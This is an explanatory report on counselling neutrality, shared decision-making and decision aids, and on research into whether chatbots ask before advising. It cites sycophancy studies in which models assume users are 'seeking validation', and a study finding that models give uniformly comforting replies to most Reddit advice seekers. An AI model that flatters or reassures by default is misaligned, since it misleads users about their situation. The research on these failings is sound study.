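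An adviser can also give a view without pressing it. When parents ask, one German geneticist tells them what he or she would probably decide, but adds that this may not be best for them and that nobody can be sure what they would do without having been in the parents' position. This takes about five unpaid minutes. It gives the parents something to react to and makes clear that it is the view of one person who is not in their situation.

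### Steering openly towards a goal

Genetic counsellors have since qualified the norm, largely because medicine has changed. When the norm took hold, genetic tests rarely led to treatment. Now a test for inherited breast cancer risk can lead to closer screening and earlier treatment for the patient and relatives. Resnicow, Delacroix and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling*, propose that counsellors encourage testing when there is good evidence that the result would improve someone's medical care. They propose that counsellors stay neutral when the benefit depends on what the person values, as with a test for Huntington's disease, where the result does not change treatment, and generally in doubtful cases too.

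The geneticists whom Eichinger and colleagues interviewed disagreed about when to be nondirective. Some thought they always should be. Others made an exception for acutely ill newborns, where a quick diagnosis might make treatment possible or spare the child further tests. One openly objected to terminations that he or she considered ethically unjustified, though others thought nondirectiveness mattered most in those cases.

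Under Resnicow and colleagues' division, an adviser would handle parts of the same conversation with the accountant differently. The adviser could urge her not to resign until she has a signed contract, because that protects nearly anyone who might take the job. Whether to give up evenings with her family for more pay is her decision, so the adviser would help her think about it without pushing.

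Resnicow and colleagues recommend motivational interviewing for cases where a counsellor should push. They distinguish a *directional* conversation, which has a goal, from a *directive* one, in which the counsellor drives the decision and uses controlling language. A doctor who wants a smoker to quit can still ask what the smoker dislikes about smoking, reflect the answers, leave the smoker to make the plan, and give clear advice if asked. Resnicow and colleagues cite hundreds of trials in which the method changed behaviour in many areas of health, though its use in genetic counselling had so far been tested mainly in small studies.

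The method accepts the complaint that all counselling steers the client, and has the counsellor steer in a direction they can justify. That only works if the goal is a good one for this person. Hardly any smoker would be better off smoking more, but nobody can say in advance that the accountant should move. The steering may also be less open than it looks. A client who knows that the doctor wants them to stop smoking may still not realise that the question "Why not a lower number?" was designed to get them to argue for change.

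When there is no justified goal, the counsellor has to stay neutral, which seems to be harder. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* quotes Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who concede in an early edition of their textbook that nondirective counselling may take even more skill, since the counsellor must avoid "inadvertently tipping the scales". It also cites a review that found many practitioners may need years to become proficient in ordinary motivational interviewing.

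### Being open about influence

Wolff and Jung (1995), in *Nondirectiveness and genetic counseling*, propose that counsellors stop claiming to have no influence. They describe counselling as a process of influence that everyone involved wants. They want counsellors to learn to recognise the influence they can and want to exert, speak openly, and keep checking how the client responds. This gives up the part of Rogers's ideal that Truax and Michie and colleagues found missing in practice, but keeps what an adviser can deliver, which is that the client decides and has a fair chance to disagree. Shared decision-making, the medical norm in which clinician and patient compare the options together, starts from a similar view.

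An adviser who worked this way might tell the accountant that they lean towards accepting, mostly because the hospital plans to cut her post, but would change their mind if her partner could not find work. They would ask what she thinks is wrong with that reasoning and make the strongest case they could for staying. She could then see the reasoning behind the advice and which part of it to challenge. An adviser who asked only about salaries and career prospects, then told her the choice was hers, might have influenced her just as much without showing her any reasoning she could challenge.

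Being open about a preference has limits too. Stating it can give it more weight, particularly when the other person sees the adviser as an expert, and a frank "I would accept" may influence the accountant more than any slanted question. Advisers also can't disclose influence they haven't noticed. Rogers wrote at length about the danger of guiding clients without meaning to, yet he responded selectively to some of a client's remarks, and it took five other psychologists rating his recordings to find out which ones.

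## Does shared decision-making lead to better decisions?

Shared decision-making leaves patients better informed and more likely to choose options that fit their stated values. There is much less evidence that it improves their health. Whether their decisions are better depends on how a good decision is defined, and the measure researchers mostly use includes part of the shared decision-making process itself.

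### Saying there is a choice, comparing the options, settling on one

Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) thought that people were using the term "shared decision-making" loosely, so in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter* they proposed four key characteristics. At least the doctor and the patient take part, both share information, both take steps towards agreeing on a preferred treatment, and they agree on which treatment to carry out. A nondirective counsellor would struggle with the third, because it is hard to work towards an agreement while hiding one's own view.

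Charles and colleagues had life-threatening illnesses in mind, where important decisions come at key points. In *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), they added that a doctor and patient may start with one approach and switch to another as they talk.

The four characteristics don't tell a doctor what to do on a Tuesday morning. In 2012 the health researcher Glyn Elwyn and his colleagues published *Shared Decision Making*, which turns the idea into three steps:

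1. **Choice talk.** The clinician tells the patient that there is a choice to make.
2. **Option talk.** The clinician describes the options, often with a decision aid, such as a leaflet or website.
3. **Decision talk.** The clinician helps the patient explore what matters most to them and reach a decision.

Elwyn and his colleagues revised the model in 2017. *From consultation to choice* describes the new first step, "team talk", in which the clinician invites the patient to work on the decision as a partner.

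An adviser following these steps with the accountant would first point out that she has more choices than yes or no by Friday. The adviser would then compare accepting, declining and asking for two days a week at home before asking which of the losses she would mind most. The order matters because, in Elwyn's model, people need information about the options to form their preferences. A patient can't say how much they would mind a side effect they have never heard of. An adviser who opens with "What matters most to you?" may get an answer that the person would change after learning about the options.

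### Four models of the doctor's role

The three steps don't specify how much the doctor should influence what the patient wants. Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) describes models that differ mainly on this point.

| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Choose the best treatment and encourage the patient to consent |
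| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Supply the facts and carry out the patient's choice |
| Interpretive | Unclear and often in conflict | Help the patient work out what they want and which treatment fits |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Persuade the patient, without coercion, of the values most worth having |

They illustrate the models with a 43-year-old woman who has early breast cancer. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. In all four versions, removing the lump and giving radiation leads to the same survival as removing the breast. The evidence on chemotherapy was mixed at the time, and the doctors differ in how they handle it.

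The paternalistic doctor tells the patient that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years. The informative doctor describes the conflicting studies, mentions a trial she could join, and offers more information. The interpretive doctor suggests that she has too much going on in her life for months of chemotherapy with a doubtful benefit, and asks, "Do I understand you?" The deliberative doctor recommends the trial, partly because it would help other women later.

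Emanuel and Emanuel reject the informative model as an ideal because people are often unsure what they want, and can reflect on their wishes and change them. The interpretive model allows for this, but a rushed doctor may present their own values as the patient's, and an overwhelmed patient may accept them. The doctor can catch this mistake by asking the woman "Do I understand you?" only if she is able to say no.

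Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. One objection is that people go to a doctor for treatment, not to have their values improved, and that the advice would depend on which doctor they saw. Emanuel and Emanuel reply that the doctor persuades rather than imposes, and that we already expect doctors to urge smokers to value their health more. This reply works best where nearly everyone agrees on the value in question. It is much weaker for the accountant, because an adviser has no special standing to tell her that ambition is more admirable than living near her sister.

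They also accept that other models suit some situations. A doctor may act paternalistically in an emergency, and may keep to the informative model in a walk-in clinic, where the doctor will see the patient only once and has little chance to learn what the patient cares about.

Shared decision-making does not fit neatly into any one of the four models. Emanuel and Emanuel complained that its advocates at the time made the doctor responsible for the facts and the patient responsible for the values, just as the informative model does. Elwyn's third step is closer to the interpretive model, because the clinician helps the patient explore preferences. Charles and colleagues' search for agreement leaves room for a doctor to argue for a treatment. Clinics that say they share decisions can therefore be doing quite different things, which makes the trials harder to compare.

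### Who scores the conversation?

Researchers score shared decision-making by having trained observers rate the conversation or by asking the participants. *Shared Decision Making in an Integrated Mental Health and Vocational Rehabilitation Intervention* lists the common tools. Observers use OPTION-12, which turns the three-talk model into 12 items, or its newer version, OPTION-5. Patients fill in the SDM-Q-9 questionnaire, and doctors have their own version.

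Patients and observers often score the same consultation differently. Observers look for particular behaviours, such as the doctor naming an alternative, while patients report how the conversation seemed to them. A patient who trusts a kind doctor may feel fully involved after hearing about only one treatment, without knowing that the doctor left out another.

Patients and clinicians may not even agree that they made a decision. *Was a decision made?* (Leppin, Humeniuk and colleagues, 2015) therefore compared their views after cancer consultations. If the doctor thinks they chose a drug and the patient thinks they discussed test results, their questionnaire answers describe different events.

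Observers can also have trouble assessing shared decision-making. One cancer clinician interviewed for *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations* said that option talk and decision talk were the same process in practice, so an observer who expects separate steps could give a low score to a good conversation. *The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making* notes that a major 2018 review found widespread deficiencies in the available assessment tools.

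Observing meetings can still reveal things that people's impressions would miss. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* describes meetings at which cancer patients joined the specialists discussing their case. Of the remarks that fitted the three-talk model, 78% were option talk, 17% decision talk and 5% team talk. The specialists usually named one option, sometimes two. They told patients that the final decision was theirs, but did not explicitly invite them into the conversation.

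### What decision aids do

The largest body of evidence concerns decision aids, which at a minimum state the decision, describe the options with their benefits and harms, and help people clarify what they care about. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest review of them from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. It combines 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and covers 71 decisions, most often about heart treatment, cancer screening and cancer treatment. The control groups got usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

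People who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge and were almost twice as likely to understand the risks accurately. They also felt better informed and clearer about their values, and were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. The evidence for all of these results was rated high-certainty.

In 21 trials with 9,377 participants, patients who used a decision aid were also 75% more likely than those given usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 40 in 100 patients would make such a choice with usual care, about 70 in 100 would with an aid. The reviewers have only moderate certainty in this result.

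The aids lengthened consultations by only about a minute and a half when clinicians used them during the visit, and made no clear difference to the length when patients used them beforehand.

Most of the trials did not report clearly whether patients or staff knew who had received the aid. Patients who know they were given something special may say they feel well informed for that reason. This is less of a worry for the knowledge scores, since feeling informed does not help a patient answer a factual question, such as what the chance of a stroke is.

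The trials also provide little evidence about the effect of asking people for their values on its own. They compare a whole package with usual care, so the facts may account for most of the effect. *A systematic review of quantitative health preference methods to support value clarification* (van Til, Peay and Osman, 2026) covers structured exercises for working out preferences, which are similar to the question about giving up two evenings for a 20% rise. Individual studies reported good results, but their designs varied too much to show whether such exercises generally improve decisions.

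### Why a match with values is not an outcome

Researchers generally call a choice informed and matched if the person knew the important facts and chose in line with the values they expressed. This follows from definitions of a good choice like the one in *Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes*, which requires that the choice rest on the best current evidence and reflect the decision-maker's values. According to *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, international standards for decision aids published in 2005 emphasised the decision process and the quality of the decision, and the leaders of the Cochrane review then organised their results around the same ideas.

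Decision aids teach people the facts and ask about their values. Trials of these aids then measure whether people know the facts and whether their choices fit their values. A good result is evidence that the aid worked, since many leaflets fail to teach people anything. But it can't show that a good process leads to good outcomes, because knowing the facts and consulting one's values are the process.

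The accountant could choose the job that best matches her stated values and still end up with the worse fit. Suppose she says that pay deserves 70% of the weight and free time 30%. On the scores given earlier, the new job is the better fit, so if she accepts it, a researcher records a match. A year later she finds that she had misjudged herself and that pay deserves only 40%. With that weight, the new job scores 5.0 and her old one would have scored 6.2, but the researcher has still recorded a match.

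Her stated values could also match her choice because the choice came first. If she had already decided to accept, she might tell the researcher that pay matters most because that would explain her choice.

None of this is a serious problem if asking about a person's circumstances and values is part of what makes advice good. *Development of a core outcome set for the evaluation of shared decision-making* notes that policy already treats shared decision-making as a patient's right, with a value of its own. Someone who accepts this can welcome the Cochrane result as showing that more patients got what they were owed, but can't also use it to persuade a sceptic that sharing decisions improves patients' lives.

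Regret is closer to an outcome, because researchers ask about it after the choice. In 22 trials, people who used a decision aid regretted their choice about as much as people who did not, and the reviewers have high certainty in this result. If the aids had moved many patients to treatments that suited them much better, regret should have fallen at least a little. But many patients would have chosen the same treatment without one.

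### Does it make people healthier?

*Shared Decision-Making in Cardiovascular Risk Factor Management* (Elias, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 randomised trials with 88,578 patients who had conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure, or who smoked. In 18 trials that measured HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, final levels were 0.2 percentage points lower in the groups that shared decisions. The plausible range for this reduction was 0.01 to 0.39 points, so the true effect may be close to zero. Blood pressure did not change. Patients stuck to their treatment better in only 3 of the 18 studies that checked, and the reviewers rated none of the trials as good quality.

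The fall in blood sugar is also hard to credit to shared decision-making. One of the 18 trials gave patients a tablet computer linked to a glucose meter and contacted them weekly for 12 weeks. Another had a nurse respond to patients' blood glucose results as they came in. A third had doctors go through six cards about diabetes drugs with the patient in a single visit. The first two approaches might lower blood sugar even if the patient had no say in the treatment.

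Reviews of diabetes care disagree about whether shared decision-making helps. *Effectiveness of shared decision-making for glycaemic control among type 2 diabetes mellitus* concludes that it significantly lowers HbA1c and recommends that clinics adopt it. *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies that found little sign of an effect on blood sugar or on whether patients took their medicine. The reviews may differ partly because they counted different programmes as shared decision-making.

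Results across illnesses are also mixed. *Outcome-Relevant Effects of Shared Decision Making* reviewed 22 trials that measured the course of the disease, and in 12 of them the groups did not differ. Overall, 39% of the relevant outcomes improved significantly. That is far more than chance alone would produce, but journals tend to favour positive results, and the reviewers considered the trials too few and too weak for a final conclusion. In intensive care, *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 trials and found no significant link with death rates.

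Health may be the wrong thing to measure, though. The woman with breast cancer had the same chance of survival with either operation, so helping her choose could affect whether she kept her breast but not how long she could expect to live. Other patients will turn down a cholesterol drug once they understand how small its benefit is. Their cholesterol will be higher as a result, but they may still have decided well.

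Asking about a patient's circumstances is more likely to produce measurable health gains than asking about their values. If a patient cannot afford an inhaler, a doctor who changes the treatment plan to account for this should expect the patient's health to improve, whatever the patient values. A doctor who asks about values learns which result the patient wants, and often no blood test can show whether asking helped.

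### What carries over to an AI adviser

Some of this evidence is about tools rather than human advisers. More than half of the 36 decision aids in Elias and colleagues' review were online, and patients in many trials used an aid on their own before seeing anyone. So there is some reason to expect that an AI assistant that gives an accurate, balanced account of the options would leave its users better informed. An assistant can also spend longer with one user without keeping others waiting. Emanuel and Emanuel thought that doctors would need considerable time to discuss values properly, and that health systems penalised them for taking it.

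Accuracy is the difficult condition to meet. *A scattered landscape* (Danner, Debrouwere et al., 2022) describes how a hospital in Kiel, Germany, set out to make up to 80 decision aids, with a systematic appraisal of the best evidence on each treatment. A chatbot usually writes its list of options on the spot, and nobody checks it before the user reads it. For a common medical decision, it could draw on an existing aid. No such aid exists for the accountant's decision about a job offer, because job offers haven't been tested in trials.

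In about six in ten of the trial reports that Elias and colleagues reviewed, clinicians were trained to use the decision aid. In one trial the training was a demonstration lasting less than three minutes, and in another it was a three-day course for nurses. Medical schools also teach shared decision-making, and Ørom and Musaeus (2026), in *Shared decision-making in medical education*, found 23 studies of how to teach it. The benefits in the decision aid trials came from the clinician and the aid together, so an assistant working alone may not match them.

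Doctors can also see how a decision turns out. *The perceptions and experiences of community nurses and patients towards shared decision‐making* describes a framework whose steps include putting a decision off and arranging follow-up. A doctor who prescribes a drug can stop it at the next appointment. A chatbot has no information about how the new job went unless the accountant comes back and tells it. This makes her like a patient at a walk-in clinic, where Emanuel and Emanuel think the doctor should mostly stick to the facts. The comparison is weaker if the assistant remembers earlier conversations.

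A surgeon also has to agree to an operation before performing it, which gives the patient a second judgment on the choice, while the accountant can accept the job whatever the chatbot recommended.

Finally, a patient whose doctor never mentioned a safer treatment may be able to sue. Since a court case in 1972, American law has emphasised doctors' duty to give patients the facts they need to choose. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* (Durand, Moulton and colleagues, 2015) reviews the research on the connection with lawsuits. The accountant would have little hope of suing over a chatbot's failure to suggest asking for another week.

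## Do chatbots ask before they advise?

Chatbots usually answer requests for advice without asking questions first. In public chat logs, about one in 12 replies to people seeking advice included a clarifying question, and models released in 2026 did little better on deliberately vague requests. But leading models ask readily in some other tests, and one that rarely asked began asking far more often after a change to its instructions. The low rates therefore seem to reflect the models' default behavior more than an inability to ask.

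### Advice requests in public chat logs

Baek and colleagues, who estimated how common advice requests are, also grouped the 16,447 requests they found by how people wrote them and had a language model record what the chatbot did in each reply.

| How the person wrote | Reply asked a clarifying question | Reply gave a direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average on most features | 6.7% | 67% |
| Open-ended, with few specifications | 7.4% | 55% |
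| Detailed requirements | 6.8% | 59% |
| Named alternatives to compare | 7.4% | 58% |
| Long, with little usable information | 8.1% | 19% |
| Short, vague and personal | 11.9% | 44% |

On average, the models asked a question in reply to about 8% of all the messages. A low rate is reasonable when people have already given the details, but the models asked almost as rarely when people had not. They asked no question in reply to nearly nine in ten of the short, vague messages.

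Long messages with little usable information did worst. They made up about one in six of the advice requests in WildChat, one of the two main collections. They surrounded an unclear request with background, and most replies neither answered it nor asked what the person meant. After Baek and colleagues adjusted for topic, model, message length and collection, the models did not ask these people significantly more questions than they asked the average group. The short, vague messages contained, if anything, less information. Models seem to ask when vagueness is easy to see. If the accountant wrote three paragraphs about her week at the hospital and mentioned the job offer near the end, she might be less likely to get a question than if she wrote "not sure about a job, help?"

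These are associations, since nobody had the same person write the same request in two ways. Two people who re-coded 100 of the replies found the same shortage of direct answers to the long messages. Baek and colleagues looked only at the first reply, so they would have missed any questions the chatbot asked later, and they left out health. Nine in ten of the messages came from two collections described in 2024 papers, so most of the replies probably come from models that few people still use.

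Earlier studies had similar findings. Baek and colleagues cite Shaikh and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that language models check their understanding much less than people do, and in 2025 that models were 16 times less likely to make follow-up requests. In the 2024 paper *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues used a classifier to sort 600 queries from a public dataset. More than 23% lacked information so important that they were hard to answer well without it. One example was "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why."

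Herlihy and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft, sorted GPT-4's replies into four types. A reply could answer directly, hedge by covering many possibilities at length, clarify with up to three questions, or interrogate with more than three. They treated interrogation as a separate type because no sensible user would work through an endless list of questions. GPT-4 answered directly far more often than it did anything else, even when the query was badly underspecified. It hedged and asked questions somewhat more as queries got vaguer.

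### Noticing a gap without asking about it

A model might answer straight away because it does not notice that information is missing. Su and Cardie (2026) tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing* with 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

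When judging whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When responding to questions, they answered more than 95% of the time without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but about at most around 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The models were probably worse at detecting ambiguity than those figures suggest, because most of them also labeled many of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that labeled 70% of questions ambiguous at random would label about 70% of the ambiguous ones correctly. Still, a model that labels a question ambiguous, even wrongly, has a reason to ask for clarification, and these models almost never asked.

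The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-4.1, and several newer generations have followed it. Trivia also differs from advice because an ambiguous trivia question has a short list of right answers, and a reply can give them all. The accountant's question has no such list, so a model has more reason to ask her, but identifying what is missing may also be harder.

A model that notices missing information may still not ask good questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested both skills on problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Models detected that information was missing but underestimated how much, and they stopped asking before they had enough to settle the answer. An adviser with this fault might ask the accountant about her partner's job prospects but not about her savings. In the earlier example, accepting was a mistake only if both went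 badly, so asking about just one would not have improved the advice.

*LexPilot* (2026), a test of how models advise ordinary people on Chinese civil law, treats asking a question and asking a useful one as separate skills. The original instructions let models predict a verdict without asking anything, so the researchers rewrote them to require a question. One model built for legal work was relatively good at spotting missing information but worse than most general models at asking useful questions about it.

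### Newer models

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of models from 2026 in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They took real requests from a commercial assistant and removed information from them in stages. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". Because they started from the full request, they knew exactly what was missing.

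Given the vaguest versions of 250 such requests, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the requests left the person's goal unclear but kept the details, the rates were 1.6%, 8.8% and 2.4%, respectively. Four open models of various sizes asked between 1% and 4% of the time, and the larger ones did not consistently ask more. Not all of the requests were for advice. About 14% of the full collection asked for a recommendation or help with a decision, and about half asked for some other kind of consultation or analysis.

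Other tests give much higher figures. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on 500 requests that each lacked crucial information. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored under 10%, but GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%.

For these scores, each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault, including four if its questions miss the most important unknown. The scores are therefore not the percentage of replies that contained a question. But the models that scored under 10% almost never asked, so not asking earns very little, and a model that scored 81% must have asked in most of the tests. The scoring method therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks.

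A better explanation is that the requests were different. Sturgeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write requests meant to need a question, and kept the ones that best fitted that aim. Zhang, Bao and colleagues used real requests with parts removed, and a model can often give a passable reply to one of those, such as suggesting a few laptops without knowing the budget. They also sorted each first reply as either asking or answering, so a reply that recommended something and then asked a question may have counted as an answer. The two teams also tested different versions of the models.

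Small additions to a prompt can also make a chatbot less likely to ask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% in Sturgeon and colleagues' test, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit or an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Companies that run chatbots usually add their own instructions, so a model may ask less in a product than in a test.

*HumanAgencyBench* also covers the claim that a good adviser leaves the decision with the person. In these tests, the user asks the model to make an important life decision and argues that it should. Models scored 39% on average for handing the decision back, with developer averages ranging from 18% for xAI's Grok models to 60% for Anthropic's. Models typically hesitated, then made a recommendation anyway. That falls short of what the test rewards, although a recommendation can still leave the choice with the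 person.

### When the setting invites questions

Models ask far more when the task gives them an opportunity. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave AI agents incomplete office tasks at a simulated company and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the session and Claude's came 50% of the way through. An adviser who asked this late could have half the advice written before learning about the user's circumstances.

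In the simulated medical consultations of *CLIMB* (2026), GPT-5.6 could ask up to 20 questions and stop whenever it liked. It asked all 20 in 334 of 336 consultations, and many of the questions were not very useful. GPT-5.6 gained about 0.27 bits of information from each question, where one bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A simple decision tree gained between 0.42 and 0.53 bits per question, though it had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to similar patients. Even so, GPT-5.6 gave little or no weight to the burden of asking another question.

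Some benchmarks also test whether a model asks for the right information. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), each problem comes with a list of points the model must settle before it answers. A second model plays the user and reveals only what the first one asks for, so vague questions yield little. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of replies to medical questions, includes a "context-seeking" theme. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that this theme checks whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. It is only one of seven themes, so a high overall score does not show that a model asks.

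### The same reassuring manner for everyone

Chatbots could still fit their advice to the person without asking, by using what the person has said. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models at least vary their manner. For 1,280 situations posted on Reddit, it compares replies chosen by the site's users with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

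Another AI model sorted each reply by whether it comforted or challenged the person, and whether it helped them see their situation realistically and decide for themselves. Depending on the model, 91.3% to 99.8% of replies were comforting and supported the person's own judgement, compared with 46.2% of human replies. Human advisers were more often blunt or purely practical, and they varied their approach with the situation. When Kumar and colleagues tried other AI judges, the size of the gap changed but not its direction.

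The human replies were not necessarily better. Kumar and colleagues trained a small model to imitate them, and it often produced cynical replies where the human had been constructively blunt. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the imitations above the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time. The study also did not count questions. But if nearly every chatbot reply is warm and supportive, the accountant can't judge from a reply's warmth whether the chatbot has considered her case.

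Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had four widely used models advise simulated carers in distress who had just learned that a relative had dementia. All four models wrote more than the carers did and offered solutions too early, before exploring the situation. Real carers might have interrupted or written more.

Generic advice can miss what the person needs. For *Can you rely on AI for money advice?* (2024), the Australian consumer group CHOICE put four questions to three chatbots, including "I can't pay rent, what should I do?" On rent and mortgage questions, ChatGPT and Meta AI referred the Australian testers to American services. ChatGPT listed the pros and cons of payday loans, but Arthur Lee, a financial counsellor, told CHOICE that if someone asked about a payday loan to buy food, he might talk about emergency food relief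 instead.

Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and *HelpBench* (2026) found that current models can give high-quality advice on privacy, safety and security. One reply in ten still contained something potentially problematic or harmful, often because the model had not considered the context enough. *HelpBench* does not settle when people need one complete answer and when they need a conversation that draws out the missing facts.

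### Why models answer instead of asking

The most common explanation is post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. In one standard method, people compare possible replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who sees "Accept, because 20% is a big rise" next to "Could your partner find work there?" may prefer the first because it looks finished, and never sees the better advice that the question would have made possible.

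Herlihy and colleagues add that raters did not write the requests, so they have to guess what the writer wanted and may like longer, more detailed replies than the writer would. Herlihy and colleagues present this as a conjecture, as do Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*.

Some evidence supports the view that post-training discourages chatbots from asking questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues took Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that asked about 2% of the vaguest requests, and added an instruction that encouraged it to ask. The rate rose to 47.2%, so the model could already ask but mostly didn't. Kumar and colleagues compared Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, before and after post-training, and found that the share of comforting, supportive replies rose from 27% to 74%. But that is a change in manner, and neither study compared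 how often the same model asks before and after post-training. The high scores of GPT-5 and Grok-4 in *HumanAgencyBench* also suggest that post-training can encourage questions as well as discourage them.

A second cause may be the text a chatbot looks up before it replies. When Su and Cardie gave their models relevant Wikipedia passages with the trivia questions, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55% on average, but the models asked even fewer clarifying questions. Su and Cardie think the passages made the questions look answerable. The drop was larger for clear questions, where there was nothing to ask, so part of it was an improvement. If the same thing happens with advice, a chatbot that searches the web before answering the accountant may be less likely to ask about her life, because it will find plenty of articles on how to weigh up a job offer.

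Models may assume that users want validation. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), researchers had models guess what users wanted, and on datasets designed to test for flattery the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". Models may also assume that users want a quick answer, but this result doesn't show that.

### Training on the rest of the conversation

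If raters undervalue questions because they see only one reply, developers could score what happens afterwards instead. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this with simulated users. Suppose ten people send the accountant's question, and accepting is right only for the seven whose partners can move. Replying "accept" suits those seven, but asking about the partner and then using the answer to make a recommendation suits all ten, so the model learns to prefer the question. If accepting were right for all ten, the two replies would tie and the method would choose the direct answer, so the model also learns not to ask needlessly.

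Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the method with three small models on factual questions that had several possible answers. Compared with models trained in the standard way, the trained models scored 4 to 5% higher at giving each simulated user the answer they had in mind, and were 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. The gains are modest, and the method looks only one question ahead.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues extended the idea to longer conversations:

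1. A strong model proposes several questions for each incomplete request, and a simulated user answers them.
2. The process repeats after each useful answer, which produces a branching map of possible conversations.
3. Each question earns a reward for the information it draws out straight away, plus the average score of the conversations that could follow it. A conversation scores higher if the final answer covers more of what the user wanted, and lower if it takes more turns.
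4. The model learns to prefer questions that earned more than the alternatives at the same point.

The table compares this training with simply telling Qwen3.5-27B to ask.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the request is vaguest | Asks when the request is complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instructed to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained on later conversation | 91.2% | 5.2% |

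With the instruction, the model asked questions almost as often when no information was missing as when some was, so a question from that version is hardly a sign of missing information. The trained version mostly asked when information was missing.

The match between the model's final answer and what the user wanted, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.38 to 0.67 for the vaguest requests. It also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests, where there was nothing to find out, so some of the gain must come from the model learning to write answers that score better rather than from asking. Removing the part of the reward based on the later conversation lowered the scores for incomplete requests by 0.06 to 0.07, which suggests that this part helped.

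The simulated users answered every relevant question, and their preferences never changed. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real people may refuse to elaborate, and that preferences can emerge or change during a conversation. This is a serious limitation for questions about values, because the accountant may not know how much she cares about her evenings until somebody asks.

The training also rewards a question that recovers something from the original request and penalises one that doesn't. A model trained this way learns to ask about what people mention when they write a full request. It is not rewarded for asking about things they would never think to mention, such as the exhaustion or caring duties that Litvak and Leqi worry about.

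## What do people leave out when they ask a chatbot for advice?

People often leave out facts that would change the advice, and they overlook many of their own aims. The best evidence on missing facts comes from health, where doctors can agree on the right advice. In a large trial, chatbots named a plausible illness about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the whole case. People who described the same cases to the same chatbots named one only about a third of the time.

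### A trial with ten invented illnesses

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do when they feel ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

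The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants read a scenario as if the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

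| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 45% | under 45% | under 45% |

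Participants with a chatbot were no better at choosing a course of action than those without one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that they named one about 35% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those without a chatbot.

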